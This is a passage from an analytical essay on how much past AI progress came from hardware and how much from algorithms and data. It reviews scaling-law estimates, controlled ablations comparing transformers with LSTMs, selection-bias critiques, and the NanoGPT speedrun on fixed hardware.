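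Researchers have also tried training the language model while it searches. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) presents TTT-Discover, which makes 512 attempts at a problem, adjusts the model's weights, and repeats this 50 times. The paper compares it with the best of 25,600 attempts by the unadjusted model, the same total number, to separate the effect of the method from that of the number of attempts.

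Two later papers describe ways to get similar results with fewer resources. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) kept the model's weights fixed and improved a written memory that the model consults. On three tasks, this beat TTT-Discover's method with about a sixth of the FLOP. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trained only a small model to give strategic advice to a large one. On a shape-packing task, it scored 83.19, against 83.72 for TTT-Discover, with 3,840 attempts instead of 25,600. The cost fell from about $283 to $120.

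Extra training can make the search worse. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), the model's results on coding tasks with detailed scores peaked after one or two training steps and then declined. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new packing records for $28, using one language model call per round and no database of earlier programs. So a capable model and an exact checker can be enough when the problem is narrow.

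Better search methods therefore cut the attempts or compute needed by a factor of roughly two to seven on the same hardware. But Novikov and colleagues found that proposals also improve when the language model does, and the model's quality depends partly on the compute used to train it. If chips stopped improving, researchers could keep making search more efficient, but better models would have to come from better training methods.

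Researchers have experimented less with checking answers, perhaps because nearly all these tasks come with a program that can score an answer. Choosing what to score can still be hard. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, experts spent months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments, because their system needs automatic scores.

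Some ideas in AI research can be tested with little compute, such as by timing a matrix routine, but testing a new training method usually requires a training run. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours on each candidate. A thousand such candidates would take 100,000 hours, as much as Khatri and colleagues' largest run. If each test were a modest pretraining run of 10²² FLOP, a thousand would use 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute of a large final model. The language model's proposals would then use a small share of the compute, and the total would depend mainly on how small a training run can be while still ranking the candidates correctly.

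## Statistical estimates from past progress

The share claim is about the past, so one way to test it is to run new programs on old machines and old programs on new ones. Researchers have done this in a few older fields of computing, where both the programs and the machines are still available.

### Older fields of computing

In 1997 the supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Michael Hippke estimated in 2020 that the chess program Stockfish would play at about the same level on a 1994 desktop computer. A better program could therefore have made champion-level computer chess possible three years earlier, without a supercomputer.

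In 2020, Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider tested programs that solve logic puzzles such as 3-SAT, running new programs on old hardware and old programs on new hardware. Programs from 2019 on hardware from about 1999 solved roughly as many puzzles as programs from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. Better algorithms had therefore helped about as much as better chips over those twenty years.

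*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) describes a similar comparison for linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints. Between about 2001 and 2020, hardware made solving these problems 20 times faster, and algorithms made it 9 times faster. For a harder version, where some quantities must be whole numbers, algorithms made solving the problems 50 times faster. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supplied 42% of the gain in the first case and 57% in the second.

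Katja Grace's 2013 report *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* covered more fields, including chess, Go and the factoring of large numbers. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Hardware therefore accounted for between half and two thirds of the total progress, counted in doublings.

Averages hide large differences between problems. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson studied 113 families of algorithms in 2021 and found that about half had improved little or not at all. For inputs of a million items, between 30% and 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware. Input size matters because many improvements change how fast the number of steps grows with the input. Replacing a method that takes n² steps with one that takes n · log₂ n cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 100 for a thousand items and about 50,000 for a million.

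Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso attributed more of the progress to hardware. They compared computing power with results in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement. Steady improvement required exponential growth in computing power. But software also improved as computers became faster, so some of the improvement attributed to computing power may have come from software.

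Robin Hanson asked why hardware and algorithms should improve at such similar rates when different people develop them by different means. He suggested that faster hardware may drive progress in algorithms by letting researchers try more of them and making some old ideas practical. This is a form of the dependence claim. The historical record fits it, but hardware improved throughout the period, so nobody could observe how fast algorithms would have improved without faster hardware.

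### Image recognition

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made the best-known early measurement of algorithmic progress in neural networks. They started from AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and retrained 15 later models to see how much compute each needed to match it. By 2019 the best needed 44 times less. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7× a year.

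The rate varied by task. Hernandez and Brown also found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute, an efficiency gain of about 3.9× a year.

The result also depends on the level of performance that researchers choose as the target. An early method can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so later methods appear to add little. But it may never reach a hard target, in which case nearly all the progress is attributed to algorithms. Epoch AI reports that the estimated pace of algorithmic progress can vary about tenfold between easy and difficult targets.

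*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that even with two fixed dates, the comparison can be made in two ways. One measures how much more compute the methods of 2020 would need to match the best model of 2024. The other measures how much less compute the methods of 2024 would need to match the best model of 2020. The two factors are equal only if the scaling curves are parallel. If newer methods help more at larger scale, the old methods might need 100 times more compute to match the 2024 model, while the new methods need only ten times less to match the 2020 model.

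In a 2022 study, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a scaling law to about a hundred image-recognition models, so they didn't have to choose a single performance target. They estimated that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it 2.5× a year, though the uncertainty range for the doubling time was four to 25 months. They attributed about 45% of the progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to larger data sets.

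### Language models up to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the same approach to 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or from an older collection, the Penn Treebank, and fitted a formula that can be written as

L = A ÷ (N · e^(pt))^α + B ÷ (D · e^(qt))^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and t is the time in years. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The terms with p and q represent algorithmic progress, which each year makes a model perform as if it had more parameters and training text. Since training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, the sum of the two rates is the growth rate of effective compute from better methods.

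In the preferred version of the formula, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that better methods were worth 22,000 times more compute, or about 3× a year. Physical training compute grew about a millionfold in the same period. Hardware's share on a logarithmic scale is then

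log 1,000,000 ÷ log 22,000,000,000 ≈ 58%

Nobody has directly observed a 22,000× gain. Ho and colleagues found no pair of models in their data that differed by even 10,000×, partly because nobody had trained an enormous language model with the methods of 2014. They also warn that some improvements may work only at large scale, in which case modern methods would not make a tiny model as good as a large one from a few years ago.

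"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" separately estimates that earlier architectures would need about 7.2 times as much compute to match the transformer, introduced in 2017. That is about a fifth of the total algorithmic gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

Ho and colleagues also took particular pairs of models and divided the credit for the improvement from one to the other among the inputs. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each contributes. In the earlier example, where effective compute rose from 1 unit to 12, hardware's Shapley value is the average of 27% and 82%, or about 55%.

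Larger models and more text accounted for 81% of the improvement in prediction between a simple network from 2012 and GPT-3, and better methods accounted for 19%. Between a transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, the shares were 93% and 7%. The share from better methods probably fell because companies began to increase their compute much faster, since algorithmic progress did not clearly slow down after 2018.

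### Newer estimates, from 3.5× to 60× a year

Estimates from more recent models are mostly higher. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) estimated how quickly the training compute needed for a fixed capability fell between 2023 and 2025. Scher measured capability by an average of ten benchmarks and, for each capability level, fitted a trend over time through the models that had reached it with the least training compute so far. The compute needed fell 16× a year in the median trend and about 60× a year in a weighted average of the trends.

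The individual lines ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year. The steepest started with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which by outside estimates reached the same level with far less compute. The line was steep because xAI had used a lot of compute for the result it got, not because algorithms improved tenfold in a week. Errors in the compute estimates also push the rate up, because a model whose compute is underestimated is likely to look like the most efficient one.

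A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell to 44×. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba also fit a fast rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which works out to roughly 40× a year.

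Scher's overall guess was 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. But this is the rate at which other developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached. They can train on the leading model's outputs, and they know that the goal is possible. Better methods may advance the leading models more slowly.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated progress among the leading models with a fitted formula. They first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then related capability to training compute:

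C = k · ln F + b

One estimate models capability as C = k ln(F) + b, where F is training compute in FLOP, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Comparing models of different sizes within three families from Meta, each trained with a single recipe, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. On the same scale, the leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year in total, so better methods and data accounted for a little over half of the improvement.

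The formula's weak point is k, which reflects how much extra compute helps. If extra compute helps less, the formula attributes more of the past improvement to better methods. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4× a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their full range runs from 1× (no progress) to 50×.

Whitfill and colleagues measured capability by the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Within a model family, this length rose as roughly the 0.45 power of training compute. For task length to double every seven months, or grow 3.3× a year, effective compute therefore had to grow about 14× a year. If physical compute grew fourfold, the remaining factor of about 3.4 must have come from better methods. Using their own data on compute, they estimated the yearly gain from better methods at 3.5×, with a 95% interval from about 2× to 37×.

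Anson Ho, who co-wrote several of these studies, reviewed them in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. His best guess for the gain across all stages of training was 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. One check that doesn't use the formulas compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The newer model used about the same training compute and did much better on a broad knowledge test, which suggests a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

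### Companies with better methods choose different amounts of compute

Most of these studies observe what companies chose to do, and a company with good algorithms may choose a different amount of compute because of them. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can badly distort the studies' estimates.

Suppose two companies train models in the same year, and one has better methods, so it reaches the same loss as its rival with a tenth as much data. A statistician who cannot observe their methods sees only that ten times as much data gave the same loss. In the fitted formula, data then has almost no effect. Because losses fell over the years, the improvement is attributed instead to the passage of time, which stands for better algorithms.

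The formula can also underestimate algorithmic progress. If the companies with the best methods also have the most data and chips, it attributes the gains from those methods to scale.

To work out the size of the error, Whitfill considers a simplified formula with data as the only input:

ln L = ln B − β · ln D − β · q · t − β · ε

Here ε measures how far a company's methods are ahead of that year's average, and the statistician cannot observe it. The rate of progress, q, is the effect of time divided by β, the effect of data. If ε and D tend to move in opposite directions, the estimate of β is too small and the estimate of q is too large.

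Experiments that trained models of different sizes with the same algorithm gave a β of about 0.37, while the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gave about 0.04. Whitfill concludes that, on a first pass, the study may have overstated the rate of progress by a factor of nine. Dividing the logarithm of the whole estimate by nine would reduce it from 3× a year to about 1.13×. Whitfill cautions that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attributed the gap to the range of model sizes in their data.

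Whitfill also simulated the problem with the real data-set sizes and dates from that study. When the true rate of improvement was 45% a year, a moderate positive correlation between good methods and large data sets reduced the estimate to 16.5%. A negative correlation of the same strength raised it to 93%.

The estimates of 3.5× and 6× are less prone to this error, because they are based on the effect of compute within model families that share a training recipe. But they rely on that effect being the same in other developers' models as in a few Llama and Qwen models.

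### Why shared progress explains few of the differences between models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) seems at first to show that general algorithmic progress hardly matters. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson tried to explain why some of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 scored higher than others on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Their formula adds the effects of training compute, release period and company, and leaves a remainder for the part of each model's score that these don't explain. The period effect represents progress shared by the whole field.

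The study used Shapley values to divide the variation in scores among the factors that explain it. As an invented example, suppose compute alone explains 40% of the variation, release period alone explains 15%, and the two together explain 50%. Compute adds 40 percentage points if it is counted first and 35 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, 37.5%. Release period gets the remaining 12.5%.

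In the real data, compute explained 32% of the differences across all models, while shared progress explained only 3% to 10%, depending on the models included. Yet the same formula implies that shared progress made compute 7.5 times more effective between the first and last periods. The midpoints of those periods are a little over a year and a half apart, so the gain is about 3.4× a year.

Both results can be right because an input explains differences among the models only to the extent that it varies among them. If companies had released all 809 models on the same day, the release date would have explained none of the differences, however fast the field was improving. The real models came out over two and a half years, but their compute varied so widely that a factor of 7.5 makes little difference. The model at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as the one at the 5th.

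The 7.5× estimate is fragile. The fitted effect is almost the same for the middle period as for the last one, so nearly all the measured progress came early. If only major developers are included, the estimated gain falls to about 2.2×, and the data are also consistent with no gain.

Mertens and colleagues then compared the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They estimated that GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. By their formula, that increase alone would have raised the score more than it actually rose, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than the formula predicted for its compute.

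OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate that implies about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while a commenter on Scher's post puts it at about 2 × 10²⁶, a twentieth as much. With the lower figure and the same formula, compute would account for about three quarters of the improvement. When Mertens and colleagues excluded all models whose compute estimates came from that outside source, scale was still the main reason for progress among the best models.

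The choice of GPT-4.5 as the end point also matters. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for the next model, GPT-5, because it concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored higher on the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built, by about as much as the leading models usually improve in a year. More training compute cannot explain that improvement, although GPT-5 also used extra inference compute to reason at length before answering.

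### Better data counted as better algorithms

All these estimates combine the effects of algorithms and data. Researchers cannot use records of past models to separate the two, because companies rarely publish their training data and usually change it along with everything else.

Epoch AI's essay gives a reason to think that data matters a great deal. At 10× a year, software would have become about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but the two models' architectures and training methods do not look different enough to explain such a gain. The essay cites researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most of the gain came from data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter the text heavily and add synthetic data, which other models write.

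Distillation, which trains a model on a larger model's outputs, can greatly reduce the training compute a model needs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. Mertens and colleagues found that the smallest model from a major developer to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro needed 50 times less compute at the end of their study period than at the start. The later model was Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and training the result on the larger one's outputs. They also estimated that Microsoft, whose Phi models are a well-known case of training on synthetic data, used compute about 60 times more efficiently than small developers.

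Hardware's share of the progress depends partly on where the better data came from. If people wrote or selected it, the gain owes little to hardware. If a large model wrote it, the estimates understate hardware's share because they leave out that model's compute, though nobody has measured by how much. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled and still found a gain of 6× a year, but developers do not always disclose distillation.

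Some of the measured gain may also come from a few older methods whose advantage grows with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues this from controlled experiments.

### Why falling prices overstate algorithmic progress

By most estimates, the price of using AI has fallen faster than the compute needed to train it. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, cite the figure and note that the decline reflects cheaper hardware, price competition and more efficient ways of serving customers, as well as better algorithms.

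Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar improves about 1.5× a year and, conservatively, that algorithms for running models improve about 3× a year. Multiplying these gives a rough total of 4.5× a year, which leaves a factor of nearly three for competition, better serving and any further gains in algorithms.

One company's profit margin has less effect on prices for models that anyone may download and run, since many companies can offer the same model. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* found that these prices fell much more slowly than prices overall. How fast prices fall also depends heavily on the chosen level of performance. In earlier work, Epoch AI found rates from 9× to 900× a year.

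A model can become cheaper to use without training becoming more efficient. The compute needed to run a model depends mainly on its number of parameters, while the compute needed to train it depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. Suppose a company halves the number of parameters and trains on four times as much text so that the model stays equally capable. Each answer then costs about half as much, but training takes twice the compute. A price index would show progress, although the company has only moved compute from inference to training.

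### Which share is larger

Training compute for the largest models has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. The table combines this rate with each estimate of software progress to give hardware's share of total progress on a logarithmic scale.

| Estimate | Software gain per year | Hardware's share | Hardware's share over the estimate's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× (1.5× to 64×) | 56% | 77% to 25% |
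| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× (2× to 37×) | 53% | 67% to 28% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× (1× to 50×) | 44% | 100% to 26% |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2× to 50×) | 38% | 67% to 26% |
| Scher | 20× (2× to 200×) | 32% | 67% to 21% |

The range for the 2024 study comes from a later recalculation with updated data and is wider than the original. Hardware has the larger share at estimates of 3× and 3.5×, and software has the larger share at 6× and above. Every range includes 4×, where the shares are equal, so none of these studies rules out either answer. If Whitfill's ninefold correction applied in full to the lowest estimate, hardware's share would be 92%.

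Scher's figure measures how fast others catch up with the leading models, so it is a poor match for the growth of compute in those models. The estimates of 3.5× and 6× are better suited to that comparison, and one implies a larger contribution from hardware while the other implies a larger contribution from software. The records of past models therefore support a rough balance between hardware and software better than a large lead for either.

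"Hardware" here also covers both better, cheaper chips and companies buying more of them, and the buying contributed more. According to Genewein and colleagues, each dollar bought about 1.5 times as much computing power every year, and companies spent about 2.5 times as much. If software improved at 3× a year, which is the lowest of the central estimates and so the most favourable to compute, better and cheaper chips account for about 17% of the growth in effective compute, higher spending for 38%, and software for 45%.

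## Training experiments that isolate single algorithms

Records of past models mix the effects of many changes, but a controlled experiment can isolate the effect of one. Researchers train a small model with and without a method and measure the method's compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more compute they would need to get the same performance without it. Repeating the comparison at several sizes shows whether the gain depends on the amount of training compute.

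### Changing one component at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested some of the main changes to language models between 2012 and 2023. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer method | Gain over the older one |
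|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each layer's calculation, not after it | 1.87× |
| The optimiser AdamW, compared with simple gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding, a way of marking the order of the words | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a different formula inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Under 1.05× |

The changes produced a smaller combined gain than these figures suggest. Gundlach and colleagues built an early-style transformer with four old components at once. Based on the separate measurements, the modern version should have beaten it by 3.55×, but the actual gain was 1.33×. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the usual design for language models before 2017. The expected advantage, found by multiplying all the separate gains, was 21.7×, but the measured advantage was 7.9×.

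Their explanation is that components are adapted to each other. A modern car with the engine of a Model T might run worse than the Model T did, so testing the old engine in the modern car exaggerates how much the engine alone improved. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers causes the same exaggeration.

Some changes are hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies of about 2× for mixture-of-experts, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even with these, the total at small scale is only about 76×, compared with the 22,000× implied by the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues.

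### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress by comparing the transformer with the LSTM at different scales. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can access every earlier token directly. To reach a loss of 5.3, the transformer needed about 10¹⁵ FLOP and the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much. To reach a loss of 4.4, the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as the transformer.

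This happens because the two scaling curves have different slopes. As an invented example with rounder numbers, suppose an old method halves its removable loss, the part above L₀, with every thousandfold increase in compute. A new method halves its removable loss with every hundredfold increase, and the two methods perform equally well at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

| Removable loss | Compute with the new method | Compute with the old method | Gain |
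|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ | 1× |
| 1/2 | 10²⁰ | 10²¹ | 10× |
| 1/4 | 10²² | 10²⁴ | 100× |
| 1/8 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁷ | 1,000× |

The gain here is proportional to the square root of the compute used with the new method. If that compute grows fourfold a year, the gain doubles every year. Somebody who compares each year's best model with the old method will measure algorithmic progress of 2× a year, even though researchers have invented nothing since the new method. The measured progress would end if compute stopped growing.

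In general, for two scaling laws with the same L₀ but different exponents b, the gain is proportional to

C^(b_new/b_old − 1)

where C is the compute used with the new method. Gundlach and colleagues measured b at 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The early-style transformer had nearly the same slope as the modern one, at 0.089. The architecture changed the slope, and the later refinements mostly shifted the curve.

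### Bigger models or more text

The other large scale-dependent gain came from changing how developers divide training compute between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger model. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times the compute would make the model about 29 times larger and train it on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that the two should grow about equally, so a developer with 100 times the compute should increase each roughly tenfold.

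Following the older rule wastes more compute as the budget grows. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla curve is correct and calculated how much compute a developer would save by following it. By their formula, the saving is about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²², and it would be about 46× at 10²⁵ if anyone still followed the older rule. They do not know which rule each developer used, so the historical gain is uncertain.

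Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 rule partly to the small models in its experiments. They also found that the 2020 analysis left out some of each model's parameters and used the same warm-up period for every run, two mistakes that had nothing to do with a shortage of chips.

### How much progress depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate a total gain of 3,360× since 2012, or about 2.1× a year. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer that follows the 2020 rule accounts for 352×, switching to the Chinchilla rule for 3.7×, and everything else they counted for about 2.6×. The first two changes depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the gain in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20×, less than the 32× they expect from ten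 years of improving chips.

The rate of progress therefore depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The series improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but its gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2×, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero.

The figure of zero depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts helps equally at every scale, which is probably wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts grew with compute. They disagree widely on its size, with one estimating 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at only 10²⁰ FLOP. If either is right, even more of the past progress depended on scale.

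The total of 3,360× is much less certain than the difference in slopes. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, though scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it.

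The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. They did not test changes to the data or any methods applied after pretraining. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would.

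It is unclear whether those later methods depend on scale. Forethought expects that reinforcement learning does, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce its successes. Data filtering may become less useful as scale increases. Forethought cites a paper in which it helped at small scale but became harmful with enough compute.

### Finding a method without a large machine

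The experiments strongly suggest that much of the benefit of past inventions came from growing compute. The dependence claim also requires that researchers could not have made those inventions without that growth.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, argue that this is often so. They call an advance compute-independent if its benefits already appear in small models, and compute-dependent if they appear only in large ones. On a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of about 3.5×. One of these, FlashAttention, saves time by moving less data but does not reduce the number of operations. Josephson, a co-author, estimates the gain from the transformer at 10× to 50× at large scale and guesses that compute-dependent advances produced about 99% of all past gains.

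That guess relies heavily on how the team classified the transformer, which they based mainly on published work, not on tests at several scales. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer already had a 7.9× advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP, a ten-billionth of a large modern training run. It should therefore count as compute-independent by Sanderson and colleagues' definition, even though its advantage grows with compute.

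Multi-query attention is a better example of a method that seems to need scale. It reduces the memory a transformer uses to look back at earlier text. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on models too small to be short of memory, so its value became clear only later. But they could have calculated the memory saving without building a larger model.

Gundlach and colleagues also warn that limits on compute could keep researchers from finding important methods, since some might do worse than existing ones at small scale. Their own experiments suggest that comparing slopes could partly solve this problem, because researchers may be able to recognise a good method before it overtakes the old one. The final experiments found the transformer's steeper slope in three days on eight V100 chips, a type that Nvidia released in 2017. This approach works only if the slope stays the same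 at larger scale, which researchers eventually have to check.

Josephson reports a similar objection from Tom Davidson, that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of modern chips, far more than most outside researchers can afford. This gives companies with more chips an advantage, but a company would keep the chips it already has if the world's supply stopped growing.

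Forethought adds that more compute makes it easier to notice a method whose advantage grows with scale. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss it. With less compute, they would need better judgement to tell a promising idea from a poorly tuned one.

### Two replies about a future on fixed hardware

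Models of a software intelligence explosion use the past rate of algorithmic progress to predict what automated researchers could achieve on fixed hardware. If growing compute inflated that rate, the prediction is too optimistic. Davidson accepts this but argues that the error is small when a company compares new methods with recent ones.

In his invented example of a company's 2025 and 2026 models, the newer methods gained about 3.3×, but the 2026 run also used three times as much compute. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods and the 2025 amount of compute. If the 2025 methods needed 2.5 times as much compute to match that model, the gain at fixed compute would be 2.5×.

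The error shrinks if the company makes the comparison more often. Suppose a new method's advantage grows as the transformer's did over the LSTM, and training compute grows fourfold a year. Three months of growth then raise the measured gain by only about 14%, while six years raise it about 25-fold. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and asks them to publish the figures. The error remains in outside estimates that compare models from many different years. His reply is also only about measurement, so it doesn't settle whether researchers would find as many new methods without new chips.

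Cunningham and colleagues consider why past inventions favoured large scale. The usual model treats capability C as effective compute, A · T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues regard the work by Gundlach and colleagues as conclusive evidence against this model, and offer an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) · T

Here an algorithm helps only if there is enough compute to use it. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. If A rises to 1,000 while T stays at 10, capability is still 100, and it would not increase until somebody built more chips.

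But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have focused on methods for large training runs, rather than ways of getting more from small ones, because they expected compute to grow. With a fixed supply of chips, people or AI systems might look for different methods, as university researchers with small budgets already do. In that case, past progress would be weak evidence of how fast algorithms would improve after a freeze.

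### A competition on fixed hardware

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition that comes close to testing this idea. Contestants try to train a model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. They all use eight Nvidia H100 chips and the same collection of text. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

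Much of this gain came from catching up, since the original program resembled the 2019 model GPT-2 and contestants first added methods that others had already published. METR classified the records with the help of an AI system and found that directly imported methods made training 6.7 times faster. Adaptations of earlier work made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas that originated in the speedrun made it another 1.6 times faster.

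The later records are therefore a better guide to the speed of new progress. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record time had reached about three minutes by January 2025, stayed there until July, and then fell by about 20% in three months. From January 2025 to March 2026, it roughly halved. So algorithms kept improving on fixed hardware, at a little under 2× a year, even after the speedrun had adopted the techniques that were easy to borrow.

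The speedrun also required little experiment compute. A 1.43-minute run on eight H100s uses roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP at most, so one 10²⁵-FLOP training run uses as much compute as about ten million speedrun attempts.

Some of the results carry over to large models. The third record introduced the optimiser Muon, which the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used in models thousands of times larger. Gundlach reports in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* that the speedrun's methods gave only slightly smaller gains in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But the competition's founder, Keller Jordan, does not expect all of them to work at scale, and some may suit only this model and this target.

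The competition also wasn't isolated from the growth of compute elsewhere. One record came from adopting FlexAttention, a newly released software library, which made training 30% faster. If no new chips were made, contestants might have fewer such tools and published ideas to borrow.

### What made GPT-2 cheaper to train

Over a longer period, the savings look much larger. Cunningham and colleagues write that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, and attribute this to algorithmic progress. METR cites an analysis by Parker Whitfill in which the fall is 707-fold. The analysis compares training times on the same hardware, so faster or cheaper chips did not contribute.

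Only about half of this speedup, on a logarithmic scale, came from needing fewer operations. METR reports that the number of operations required fell by about 1.6× to 1.7× a year, which compounds to between 27× and 41× over seven years. The remaining factor of 17 to 26 came from everything else, including software changes that let the same chip perform more operations per second, such as FlashAttention and the use of 16-bit numbers instead of more precise ones.

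A developer who switches from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers can train much faster because chips have a higher top speed for 16-bit numbers. The switch need not change the percentage of top speed that a training run achieves. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* points out that this percentage varied by less than 2× over six years in large training runs, but that doesn't rule out a gain of that size from better use of chips.

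Another widely quoted figure does include hardware. In a note that Willison (2026) reproduces, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calculates that OpenAI paid about $43,000 to train the largest GPT-2 in 2019. Karpathy matched that model for $672 in 2024, and by January 2026 he could train a slightly better one for about $73, roughly 1/600 of the original cost. Gundlach's analysis of the 2024 replication allows a rough breakdown of the savings.

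| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper computation, 2019 to 2024 | About 10× |
| Fewer operations, mainly from better data and better use of it, 2019 to 2024 | About 3× |
| Better use of the chips, 2019 to 2024 | About 2× |
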